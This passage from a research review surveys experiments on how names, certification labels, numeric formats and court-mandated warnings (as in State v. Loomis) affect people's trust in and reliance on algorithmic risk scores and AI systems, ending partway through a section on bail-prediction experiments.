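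### From opinions to advice-taking

These outcomes are all opinions, but Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) also measured behavior in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*. Their first experiment asked 115 people whether they would prefer advice from a human or from systems with various names, either for predicting stock prices or for measuring romantic attraction. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to a name and a task and measured reliance by the weight of advice. Participants preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and were more likely to follow its advice, both for stock prices, which have a right answer, and for romantic attraction, which is more subjective.

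A name can therefore change reliance as well as stated trust, at least among people with little at stake. But "chatbot" is a weak comparison, because it suggests a program built for conversation, and people could sensibly doubt such a program's stock predictions. Courts are unlikely to use that word for a risk score. Their realistic options are words like "assessment", "instrument" and "tool", which differ much less in what they suggest, and Chacon and colleagues did not set out to compare those.

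The most favorable name may also depend on whether the system has just made a mistake. In three experiments on how consumers react to system failures, people responded more favorably after an error if the experimenters had described the system as "AI" rather than "algorithmic". This is the reverse of the call-center result, in which people trusted "AI" less than "algorithm". People may find AI's errors easier to excuse because they think of it as complex and still learning, whereas they expect a fixed rule to work. The evidence does not support a fixed ranking of names from least to most authoritative, because the effect varies with the task and the alternatives, and apparently with how well the system has been performing.

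### Certification labels and seals

A certification label is a stronger claim than a name because it means that a regulator, auditor or other institution has approved the system. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people, chosen to match the census, and interviewed another 12. Survey respondents reported more trust in AI systems with a label and more willingness to use them. The effect appeared in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios but was larger in high-stakes ones, the category that would include courts and hospitals. In the interviews, labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about performance, the main thing a label on a risk score would need to certify, were harder to address.

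In three newer experiments, reported in *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) also found that a simple certification label increased trust in an AI system and the intention to use it. A label listing the principles behind it had a stronger effect than a plain one. The label's effect on intention to use came mostly through cognitive trust, which is confidence in a system's competence and reliability, rather than affective trust, which is more like an emotional bond. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, they describe the effects as holding in both low- and high-stakes situations.

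The first of these experiments had a small, unusual sample. The researchers recruited people through social media and direct messages, and excluded 38 who failed an attention check by agreeing that they had never used a smartphone. About two-thirds of the remaining 128 lived in Germany, and their average age was under 28. The outcomes were again ratings, this time of trust and of what people intended to do.

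After seeing a certified system, people trusted an uncertified one less. In a market where only some tools are certified, certification could therefore lower trust in competing tools as well as raise trust in the certified ones. That is useful if certification reflects quality. But a tool may be uncertified only because the county that owns it can't afford the process, and users would then trust it less for a reason unrelated to its predictions.

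In a preregistered online experiment reported in *In seal we trust*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that trust seals generally did not affect how much participants trusted an AI system. Trust rose only among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals that verify a system, although they understood these less well than any other kind.

All of these teams measured what people said about AI systems in general, so the disagreement doesn't come from some studies surveying opinions and others observing behavior. The issuer is a more promising explanation. A seal from a respected body passes on some of that body's reputation, while one from an unfamiliar body gives readers little reason to change their minds. But participants already had views of the institutions, and people who trust institutions may differ in other ways from people who don't, so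 this pattern is weaker evidence than the comparison between having a seal and having none. If the pattern holds, the same statement of approval could affect two judges differently depending on what each thinks of the agency behind it. A label's effect would then depend on something other than the tool's quality, as the scientific-authority hypothesis predicts, but it would be far from automatic.

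### What happens after people use a certified system

Most of these experiments end before anyone has used the system. Professionals see a tool hundreds of times, and that experience could strengthen a label's effect or erase it. The most directly relevant experiment varied both certification and reliability. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, which describes it, is an AI consultancy's summary of an academic paper with the same title, so its details deserve some caution.

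According to the summary, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those with a certified system trusted it somewhat more (an average rating of 3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, trust and vigilance depended on how reliable the system had been, and certification no longer had a direct effect on either.

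Certification did have some effects. When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, and this disappointment lowered their trust. Certification also seems to have improved one aspect of reliance, since people who saw the certificate on an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often. This doesn't show that certification reduced over-reliance, which means following incorrect advice.

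If the summary is accurate, a label's scientific authority can fade quickly once people see results, but in practice not all users see them. A nurse who responds to a sepsis alarm will often learn whether the patient had sepsis. A judge who jails someone with a score of 5 never finds out whether that person would have been arrested again, and may hear about the people she releases only when something goes wrong. This makes bad predictions much harder to notice, so a label might keep its influence longer in a courtroom than it did in the experiment.

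### Approval against performance in 36,000 imaginary visits

A label might affect people only because they have no better information. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) gave people both a label and better information. They used a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between invented options whose features the researchers vary at random. Because approved and unapproved options are alike on average in every other respect, any difference in how often people choose them must be due to the approval.

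The researchers asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. An AI system would photograph the rash and give an initial diagnosis. Each person chose between two visits in each of six pairs and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis, which gave 36,000 observations. The visits differed in the system's performance, its training data, whether a clinician was present, and whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Mayo Clinic or the local hospital had approved or certified the system.

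| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about the same as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI about the same as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
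| Representative training data | No information about data | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local hospital certification | 7.8 |

By design, people chose half of all visits, and about half of the visits had FDA approval. An increase of 11.1 percentage points therefore means that they chose roughly 56% of the approved visits and 44% of the unapproved ones. By the same arithmetic, they chose about 31% of visits in which the AI was worse than a general practitioner and 63% of those in which it was better than a specialist.

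Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance was the most important factor, nearly three times as important as FDA approval. That ratio depends on the range of performance levels they offered, because most of the gain came from avoiding a system worse than a general practitioner. Moving from general-practitioner level to specialist level added only 5.7 points, and moving from specialist level to better than a specialist added 7.7. Each of these steps was worth less than FDA approval, and a hospital is more likely to be choosing between two decent systems than between a bad one and an excellent one.

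Participants also responded to who approved the system. Approval from the Mayo Clinic carried as much weight as approval from the federal regulator, and approval from the local hospital carried less. Bracic and colleagues note that local review can show whether a system works well in the place where patients will encounter it. The local hospital's approval may therefore have been the most relevant to participants' own care.

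These results support part of the hypothesis that labels confer authority regardless of validity. At any given level of stated performance, approval made people more likely to choose a system and to trust its diagnosis. The hypothesis also predicts that a label helps a poor system as much as a good one, but the results don't settle this because Bracic and colleagues report the average effect of approval across all levels of performance. It is reasonable to prefer an approved system when the stated performance is the same, because a claim that an AI is as good as a specialist is more believable if a regulator has looked into it.

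In the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, Bracic points out that the study records the choices people make and not only their stated priorities. This is an advantage over asking people to rank features, since someone may call regulation very important and then ignore it when choosing. But the design has other limits. The rash was imaginary, and every visit involved AI, so nobody could refuse it. The experiment can show which of two AI systems people would pick, but not that FDA approval would persuade a patient to accept AI at all or lead a doctor to change a diagnosis. Participants also saw all the relevant facts in a short table, which real patients rarely do.

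### The nearest test of a validation claim

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), the Mayo Clinic researcher Zhu and colleagues showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The labels varied in eight ways, including whether they mentioned regulatory approval, whether accuracy was high or low, and whether the validation was internal or external.

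When patients chose between pairs of labels, regulatory approval raised the chance that they would trust a device by 19.3 percentage points, and high rather than low accuracy raised it by 16.6. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance. For willingness to use the device, approval added 13.3 points and high accuracy 14.9. Approval therefore had about as much effect as accuracy here, whereas among the rash patients it had far less effect than the best performance. Patients may have felt that the gap between "high" and "low" accuracy was smaller than the gap between a system worse than their doctor and one better than a specialist.

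The type of validation had little effect. Replacing an internal validation with an external one increased trust by 2.8 points and willingness to use the device by 3.6. In a second experiment, the same patients rated labels one at a time, which is closer to how people usually encounter a device. The type of validation then had no detectable effect on any rating, including trust, doubts, and intention to use the device. Approval, however, reduced patients' doubts and made them less likely to want a second opinion.

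Patients hardly distinguished between the two, although external validation is the harder test. Zhu suggests that the difference may have been too technical for laypeople, or that phrases such as "tested and evaluated" may have reassured them that somebody had taken care of validity, especially since the instructions said their own health care provider had recommended the device. If the second explanation is right, patients would trust a device with a weak validation claim nearly as much as one with a strong claim, which is a serious problem if "validated" can describe either.

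The experiment can't confirm that, because it compared two kinds of validation with each other. No patient saw a label without a claim of validation, so the results don't show whether such a claim increases trust. Patients may have ignored it completely.

Official approval affected patients with high health literacy more than those with low health literacy. It raised trust by 25.1 points in the first group and 13.6 in the second, and willingness to use the device by 19.9 and 5.8 points, respectively. High accuracy also influenced the high-literacy group more, so perhaps they read the labels more carefully.

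### Nonsense equations and expert witnesses

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested the effect of scientific authority more directly than experiments on names and certificates do. Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of the research in two published abstracts, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology. He added a sentence to one abstract or the other. The sentence came from an unrelated paper and contained an equation that made no sense in its new setting. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher.

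This experiment gives the clearest evidence that a scientific appearance alone can impress people, because the equation added to the abstract was meaningless, whereas a regulator's approval might indicate quality. The effect did not appear among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. If the same pattern held for risk scores, judges would be more susceptible than doctors, since few judges have a technical degree, but that is a large extrapolation. Rating an abstract has no consequences for anybody, and the participants had little else to go on, whereas a judge has a case file, two lawyers and usually years of experience.

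Research on mock jurors, however, suggests that a scientific label is not enough to give a prediction authority. In *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making in Capital Sentencing* (2001), Krauss and Sales asked people to act as jurors at the sentencing stage of a death-penalty case, where the defendant's future dangerousness was at issue. Some heard an expert give a clinical opinion, based on professional judgment, while others heard an actuarial prediction, based on a statistical instrument. The clinical opinion influenced the jurors more, even after they had heard the other side challenge the expert.

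Later experiments suggest that the preference depends on how people are thinking at the time. Krauss, Lieberman and Olson (2004) prompted some mock jurors to think analytically and others to rely on intuition and feeling. The analytical group gave more weight to actuarial testimony, and the intuitive group gave more weight to clinical testimony. Lieberman, Krauss and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated hearing on whether to confine a sexual offender, but only among men. Both studies compared small groups in artificial trials, and the difference between men and women in particular needs more replication before anyone relies on it.

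The mock-juror experiments fit risk scores better than Eriksson's does in that participants were judging a person's dangerousness. They fit worse in that they compared a statistical prediction with a clinician's, and most jurors also see a clinician as a scientific authority, often one with a more vivid story to tell about the defendant. Jurors who prefer a psychiatrist to an actuarial table might still use the table if no psychiatrist were available. At a bail hearing, the judge usually has a score and her own impression but no psychiatrist. Whether words like "validated" make her give the score more weight is an open question.

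### The experiment that would settle it

None of these researchers randomly varied the word "validated" for judges or clinicians while keeping the tool's accuracy the same. Zhu came closest, but the participants were patients and no condition left validation out. Researchers who measured reliance varied other words, and those who varied official approval mostly measured trust or hypothetical choices. The evidence on whether "validated" gives a risk score undeserved authority over professionals is therefore indirect and mixed. Patients favored approved systems and graduates were impressed by a meaningless equation, which lends the claim some support. However, seals mostly had no effect and jurors preferred clinical opinion, which is some evidence against it.

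Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by giving judges a set of case files, asking them to estimate each defendant's risk, then showing them a score and asking again. Half the judges would read that the score came from "a validated risk assessment instrument" and half that it came from "a points scale". Within each half, some would get scores from a tool with an AUC of about 0.70 and the others from a tool with an AUC of about 0.54, roughly that of Colorado's old tool when its evaluators reported that it "validates". The difference in the weight of advice between the two descriptions would measure the effect of the wording. If that effect were as large for the weak tool as for the strong one, the hypothesis would be right, at least for judges working from files.

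## Experiments on numbers, frequencies and words such as "high risk"

Researchers have tested how professionals respond to the format of a prediction more often than how they respond to a tool's name. They recruited forensic clinicians (the psychologists and psychiatrists who assess people for courts and secure hospitals) for several of the experiments, and judges for one. They expressed the same risk as a percentage, as a frequency such as "20 out of 100", as a comparison with the average, or as a word.

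### Estimates that depend on the answer sheet

In the first of these experiments, reported in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) gave 137 forensic clinicians short descriptions of eight invented psychiatric patients. The clinicians made their own estimates of the probability that each patient would harm someone within three years. They also said whether each patient was dangerous and whether the patient should be forced into hospital if he or she refused to go.

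About half the clinicians marked their estimates on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The others used a scale with more options at the low end, such as 1%, 2% and 5%, and a top option of "greater than 40%".

| | Scale from 0 to 100% | Scale with more small options |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of harm | 41% | 19% |
| Patients judged dangerous | 33% | 33% |
| Patients judged in need of coercion | 35% | 35% |

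The second scale more than halved the risk estimates but had no effect on the decisions. Slovic and Monahan counted every answer of "greater than 40%" as 70%, so a lack of large numbers on the scale doesn't explain the lower estimates. Both groups ranked the eight patients in almost exactly the same order. One patient's average estimated risk was 52% on the first scale and 27% on the second, but that patient ranked third or fourth most dangerous on both.

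Slovic and Monahan concluded that the clinicians had used the options like points on a rating scale, with little regard for what the numbers meant. They marked a moderately worrying patient somewhat past the middle, whatever number was printed there. As a result, the meaning of a 20% estimate depended on the scale. Of the patients given that estimate, clinicians called only 2% dangerous on the first scale and 53% on the second.

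The researchers saw this as a reason to base probabilities on statistical studies instead of clinicians' judgment, which is an argument for risk scores. But a statistical tool only provides the number, and if "20%" had no settled meaning for the clinicians who wrote it, it may not have one for a judge who reads it either. The result also complicates research on reliance, because the weight of advice is calculated from people's numerical estimates. Two experiments with different answer scales could produce different weights even if their participants found the score equally convincing.

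A follow-up, *Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), replaced the invented patients with summaries of real cases and found the same effect. Teaching clinicians how to make such judgments did not remove it. Neither did asking how many patients out of 100 would be violent instead of asking for a probability.

### "20%" and "20 out of 100"

In another part of the 2000 research, clinicians read an expert's risk estimate instead of making their own, then decided whether to discharge a patient, "Mr. Jones", from a psychiatric hospital. Among those told that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, 21% refused to discharge him. Among those told that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit one, 41% refused. These figures come from *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (2005), a later review by Slovic, Peters and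 colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2000 research.

This is strong evidence that wording alone can change a professional's decision, at least in a hypothetical case. The two statements are mathematically equivalent, so nothing about Mr. Jones could justify the different decisions. But the experiment doesn't show which group was right, because that depends on how bad it is to keep a harmless patient in hospital compared with releasing a violent one.

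The researchers think this happens because frequencies produce frightening images. In follow-up studies, people who read a percentage tended to imagine one person who was unlikely to hurt anybody. People who read a frequency imagined violent patients, such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone". Slovic and colleagues connect this with an experiment in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over a bowl with 1 in 10, although they knew the odds were worse. They pictured the winning beans and neglected the rest. In the same way, a clinician may picture the 20 violent patients and forget the other 80.

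There is also a less emotional explanation. "20 out of every 100" makes it obvious that some of these patients will hurt people if hospitals keep discharging them, while a clinician can more easily read "a 20% chance" as "probably not" and stop there. On this account, the frequency frightened clinicians because it made them notice a real danger.

Frequencies had a different effect when clinicians made the estimates themselves. Slovic and colleagues found that clinicians who answered in frequencies gave lower estimates on average than those who answered in percentages, but considered the patient a higher risk at any given estimate. Someone who finds "10 out of 100" more worrying than "10%" may choose a smaller number to express the same concern. If so, the two effects would partly cancel when one clinician writes a frequency and another reads it. They don't cancel for a computed score, because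 the formula gives the same result whether the software displays it as "20%" or "20 out of 100", so the reader gets the full effect of the format.

The researchers mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. Because the wordings were randomly assigned, the 28% response rate doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but the members who replied may react differently from those who didn't.

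### Why the effect may be limited to some professionals

If frightening images explain the result, a more graphic description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious. *Communicating violence risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002) tested this on 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Some read a vivid description of the violent outcome and others a bland one, and the study again compared frequencies with probabilities. Vivid descriptions and frequencies both led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities.

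That pattern is consistent with the theory about images, since someone who works in a secure hospital has probably met violent patients and can picture one easily. But it could also have appeared by chance, because the researchers divided a fairly small sample by workplace. Either way, the doubling of refusals, from 21% to 41%, does not show how professionals in general react to frequencies. It is better read as a finding about people who deal with violence at work, and even for them the size of the effect is uncertain.

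In a University of Alabama study, also titled *Communicating violence risk*, 403 judges from around the United States each read one of ten versions of a hypothetical case about committing someone to a psychiatric hospital. In six versions, an expert predicted violence with a category, a probability or a frequency. In the other four, the expert either described the person's risk factors or explained how to manage the risk.

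Predictions led to stricter rulings than descriptions or management plans did, but the format of the prediction made no difference. The judges rated categories as the most useful of the three formats. Only about 80 judges saw each format, so the study could easily have missed a small effect, though it would probably have detected one as large as the gap among Slovic's clinicians. Format mattered less than the judges' legal philosophy and how much they feared releasing someone who then became violent.

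### What people understand by "high risk"

A risk category replaces the number with a word. This avoids the choice between percentages and frequencies, but it helps only if people agree on what the word means. *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?* (Hilton, Carter and colleagues, 2008) found that 60 forensic clinicians disagreed about what such words meant. The words they chose to describe the risk of one group of violent offenders also depended on which other group they had been comparing it with. A clinician who works mainly with very violent people may therefore call someone "moderate" risk whom a colleague elsewhere would call "high".

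Hilton and colleagues also found that adding terms such as "high risk" to a numerical probability had no effect on the clinicians' hypothetical decisions. The sample was small, but the finding is plausible, because someone who already knows that the probability is 30% learns little from the word "high". Words may still influence decisions based on real reports. A COMPAS report, for example, shows "high" beside a decile instead of a probability, so the reader may need the word to work out what the number means.

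A risk category given without a number can mislead people. In *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (2019), 155 people who had served on criminal juries read about a hypothetical defendant. Those who were told only that he was a "medium risk" greatly overestimated how likely he was to reoffend. But the format did not affect the sentences participants chose or whether they would release him. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of the same research, advises experts to present the risk in several formats together.

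The format here changed people's estimates of the risk but not their decisions, just as the change of answer scale did in the 1994 experiment. One reason may be that a juror can raise her estimate from 30% to 60% and still choose the same sentence, because both numbers are above the point at which she would want prison. If so, the format should matter most in borderline cases, and Mr. Jones, with his 20% risk, may have been one.

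### One Static-99R score in three formats

The Static-99R is a points scale that evaluators use to estimate how likely a man who has committed a sexual offense is to commit another. They can report the same score as a category, as a multiple of the typical offender's risk, or as the reoffending rate of men with that score. Varela and colleagues (2014) tested all three formats on 211 people who had reported for jury duty in a city. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* describes the experiment in detail.

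In Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports*, participants read a short tutorial on the Static-99R scale and a description of a "Mr. Donaldson" and his crimes. His score was either 1 or 6. They then rated, from 1 to 6, how likely he was to reoffend, how dangerous he was, and whether he needed the strictest supervision. The researchers combined the three ratings into one.

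| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 | Did ratings differ between the scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | "Low" | "High" | Yes |
| Relative risk | Three-fourths of the typical rate | 2.91 times the typical rate | Slightly, but not significantly |
| Reoffending rate | 9.4% in five years | 31.2% in five years | Hardly at all |

Only the words "low" and "high" led people to see the two men as clearly different. Participants who read "high" also rated the high-scoring man as riskier than participants who read a statistic for the same score did. A defendant with a high score would therefore do better if the expert gave the jury the percentage instead of the word "high".

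The numbers may have had little effect because participants already had firm views. When asked whether Mr. Donaldson would commit a new sexual offense within five years, 95% said yes, although some of them had just read that the rate for men like him was 9.4%. With that expectation, they may have found both 9.4% and 31.2% too low to believe. The category made participants more responsive to the score, but this doesn't show that it made them more accurate. If 31% of such men reoffend, a reader who becomes even more certain that this one will reoffend becomes less accurate.

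The relative format produced the clearest misunderstanding. Of the people who read that Mr. Donaldson's reoffending rate was about three-fourths of the typical offender's, almost 80% said he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend. Readers also need to know the average rate to interpret a relative risk correctly. A juror who wrongly assumes that 60% of sexual offenders reoffend would calculate a risk of 45% for the low scorer and an impossible 175% for the high scorer.

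Even the percentages depended on the choice of comparison group, which most jurors would not know about. The rates of 9.4% and 31.2% came from a group of unusually high-risk men. In routine samples, which are appropriate for most evaluations according to the scale's workbook, the five-year rates for the same two scores are 3.8% and 14.7%. An expert can therefore truthfully report either 31.2% or 14.7% for a score of 6.

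Experts differ in how they use this freedom. In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) surveyed 109 evaluators who work on cases about confining sexual offenders after their prison terms. Most said they reported at least one reoffending rate, but they agreed on little else, and their practices differed depending on whether they usually worked for the defense or the state. The format a jury sees may therefore depend on which side hired the expert.

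Readers of risk assessments can also favour one side. *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions* (Scurich and Krauss, 2013) reports a simulated hearing of the same kind. Mock jurors who voted to confine the man considered a risk assessment highly acceptable if it indicated high risk and much less acceptable if it indicated low risk, although the substance of the assessments was identical. This casts some doubt on the idea that a scientific instrument has authority of its own, since these jurors seem to have accepted the science when it supported their verdict. But the experiment can't show whether the verdict or the acceptance came first, because jurors who believed the assessment would also have been more likely to vote with it.

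### A 12% risk written five ways

An invented case shows what each format leaves out. Suppose that a tool puts a Mr. Keane's risk of reoffending at 12%, and that the average for people leaving the same prison is 6%. A report could truthfully describe him in any of these ways:

| What the report says | What the reader cannot learn from it |
|---|---|
| "He has a 12% chance of reoffending" | Whether 12% is high or low for people leaving this prison |
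| "12 out of 100 people like him will reoffend" | The same, and in what respects they are "like him" |
| "His risk is twice the average" | His own risk and the average |
| "88% of people like him will not reoffend" | Whether 88% is better or worse than usual |
| "High risk" | His risk, the average and where "high" begins |

The first version gives Mr. Keane's absolute risk, which is his own chance of reoffending, and the third gives his relative risk, which compares him with other people. Relative risk is useful for deciding whom to supervise first when a probation office has only a few officers. It is a poor guide to whether to detain someone, because "twice the average" could describe a risk of 2% against an average of 1%, or 80% against 40%. In Mr. Keane's case, it means 12 reoffenders in every 100 people instead of six. Detaining everyone like him would hold 88 people who would not have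 reoffended for every 12 who would.

The fourth version contains the same information as the first but describes the good outcome. Psychologists call this positive framing, and the Public Safety Assessment's wording about "pretrial success" is an example. Framing could matter a good deal in decisions about committing people to psychiatric hospitals, which Scurich and John (2011) studied in *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*. Under the law, these decisions often depend on whether someone is "likely" to cause harm. A judge who reads "88% will not" can conclude that harm is unlikely without first having to decide, as a judge who reads "12% will" must, whether 12% counts as likely.

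None of the five versions states what period the prediction covers or what counts as reoffending. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* shows how much the period can matter. A 7% risk of breast cancer is high over the next five years but low over a lifetime. In Mr. Keane's case, 12% could mean any arrest within six months or a violent conviction within ten years, and a reasonable judge would treat these very differently.

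A fuller version would be: "Of 100 people with this score, about 12 are arrested for a violent offense within two years and 88 are not. The average for people leaving this prison is 6 in 100." This is two sentences instead of two words and omits the uncertainty in the 12, but it gives the absolute risk, the comparison, both outcomes, the event and the period. It also uses frequencies, which could make some clinicians more cautious. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports the surveys behind a design for telling people their risk of dying from the disease. The design used percentages throughout and translated them into a frequency once, to balance the impressions the two formats give. That seems a sensible compromise for risk scores as well, though its effect on judges is unknown.

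### Giving "high" one meaning across tools

Many users like categories, so some researchers have tried to standardize them rather than drop them. Hanson and colleagues (2017), in a report for the Council of State Governments Justice Center, proposed five levels for use with any tool. Each level describes a group of people, including how likely they are to reoffend and how much help they tend to need. Each tool's developers then work out which scores belong at each level. In principle, a probation officer who reads "Level IV" would know roughly what it means without knowing which tool produced it.

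Researchers have since applied standard levels to other scales, including a short one called the BARR-2002R. *Improving Our Risk Communication* describes that work and argues that even the most valid assessment becomes meaningless if its users misinterpret the result. That is a good reason to define the words, and a shared definition is clearly better than a different one for each tool and county.

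But shared definitions can't make two tools agree about a person. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* compares the Static-99R, which uses fixed facts, with the VRS-SO, which also includes things that can change. Its review of earlier research notes that similar tools for sexual offending do not necessarily put the same man in matching categories, or even rank people in the same order. If one tool ranks a man as riskier than his cellmate and the other ranks him as less risky, then wherever the cut-offs are set, the tools can agree on each man's label only if both men are in the same level.

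The levels are also still bands, so they lose detail. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, a 2026 study of a tool for predicting violence by psychiatric patients, warns that grouping people as low, medium or high can hide differences in risk and worsen calibration. One word also cannot stand for one probability when some outcomes are much more common than others, so a reader who sees "high" for two outcomes still doesn't know how likely each one is. For example, a 15% chance of a new sexual offense is well above average, whereas a 15% chance of missing a court date might be among the lowest in the county.

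### From an expert's report to a court printout

No one was discharged, committed or sentenced as a result of these experiments. Most of the cases were invented, and clinicians saw only summaries of the real ones. The estimate also usually came from an expert. The clinicians who judged Mr. Jones's case read another professional's assessment, and the potential jurors read an evaluation with a tutorial attached. At a real hearing, a lawyer can ask an expert what "high" means or which comparison group the percentage came from, but a judge reading a pretrial report often has only the document itself.

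She also sees the same format every week, whereas almost everyone in these studies saw it once. Familiarity could make "20 out of 100" less shocking, or it could lead a judge to settle on her own meaning of "high" that nobody corrects. There is little evidence either way. Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, note that even as pretrial tools have spread across the United States, few researchers have studied what affects the decisions people make with them.

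These experiments also leave out the format of the Public Safety Assessment, a position on a scale such as "5 out of 6". Because it looks like "20 out of 100", a hurried judge could misread it as a frequency, but none of the researchers tested this.

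## Experiments on warnings, stated accuracy and the timing of the score

A court concerned about how judges use a risk score can add a warning, state how often the tool is wrong, or show the score at a different time, all without changing the score's wording. Wisconsin's Supreme Court chose warnings, and researchers have since tested them on members of the public.

### The five warnings in *State v. Loomis*

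In 2013, Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offenses connected with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part but admitted driving the same car later that evening. He pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, two of the lesser charges. A corrections officer included a COMPAS assessment in the report for his sentencing, and the trial judge referred to the assessment when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision.

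Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He said that he could not check whether the score was accurate because COMPAS is a trade secret, that his sentence was not individual because the score described groups of people, and that the formula took his gender into account. The state's Supreme Court rejected these arguments in 2016. *State v. Loomis*, a Harvard Law Review comment on the case, recounts the court's reasoning. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that Loomis could have disputed the information that went into the score, that judges were free to disagree with the result, and that including gender made the predictions more accurate.

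But the court also set limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also include five warnings:

1. COMPAS is proprietary, so its owner does not disclose how it calculates the scores.
2. The scores rely on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
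3. COMPAS uses a national sample, and nobody has cross-validated it on Wisconsin's population.
4. Studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
5. Its developers designed it to help the Department of Corrections make decisions after sentencing.

The third warning directly qualifies the word "validated", since it tells judges that the evidence comes from somewhere else. But none of the five warnings includes a number, so a judge who reads them learns that there are reasons to doubt the score, but not whether to discount it slightly or ignore it.

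The Harvard Law Review made this objection and predicted that the warnings would not work. It argued that most judges would not understand the tools well enough to correct for their faults, and that influential bodies were encouraging judges to use them. It also expected judges to anchor on the scores, meaning they would stay close to a number they had already seen, even a poor one. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem", and criticized her colleagues for refusing to let Northpointe file a brief.

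### Changed estimates, unchanged bail decisions

The prediction rested on general psychology. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested it directly in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, although they asked about bail and the court's rule concerns sentencing. They showed 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases whose outcomes were known. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the same title, the warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not whether they granted bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

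The researchers then tried several other versions:

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Put the warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Also told people that the predictions had low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| Showed the prediction without asking for a decision first | Warnings still had no effect on bail decisions |
| Included more cases of violent crime | Essentially the same |
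| Gave feedback and paid people for correct answers | A small effect, with weak statistical support |
| Added strong graphical warnings to the feedback and payment | People followed the advice less, but at the wrong times |

The plain-language version makes it unlikely that people failed to understand the court's legal prose. If the warnings also had no effect in the version without a first decision, the result cannot be explained entirely by people sticking to an earlier answer out of consistency.

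Only the graphical warnings clearly changed decisions, and they did harm by making people less likely to follow the advice when it was closer to the truth. General warnings have this weakness because they don't identify which scores are wrong. Someone who takes such a warning seriously can only trust every score less, which improves her decisions only if her own judgment is better than the tool's.

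Most of the estimates may not have crossed the point at which people would decide differently. The same may have happened with the former jurors who overestimated a "medium" risk but chose the same sentences. For example, a participant might refuse bail to anyone whose risk she puts at 50% or more. A warning that lowers all her estimates by five points would then change her decision only for defendants she would otherwise have put between 50% and 55%. If her estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, that would be two or three defendants out of fifty, which an experiment could easily miss.

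She might also lower her threshold along with her estimates. The clinicians in Slovic and Monahan's experiment seem to have done something like this, since a different answer scale halved their estimates of violence but did not change whom they considered dangerous. Or she might decide on bail from the charge and the criminal record, and work out a percentage afterwards. If thresholds explain the result, warnings help or harm a few borderline defendants, but if people decide first and estimate later, warnings affect nobody. The average results don't show which explanation is right, but an experiment measuring only estimates would have found an effect of Wisconsin's warnings and missed that they made no detectable difference to who got bail.

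### How far people followed the advice at all

Warnings can reduce reliance on a score only if people rely on it to begin with. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), an earlier bail experiment, suggests that laypeople do so only a little. Online workers read short descriptions of fifty defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave each person's sex, age, charge and criminal record. They predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. The researchers asked for predictions instead of bail decisions because laypeople might disagree about when jail is justified. The workers then saw a computer program's prediction, were told that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and could change their answer.

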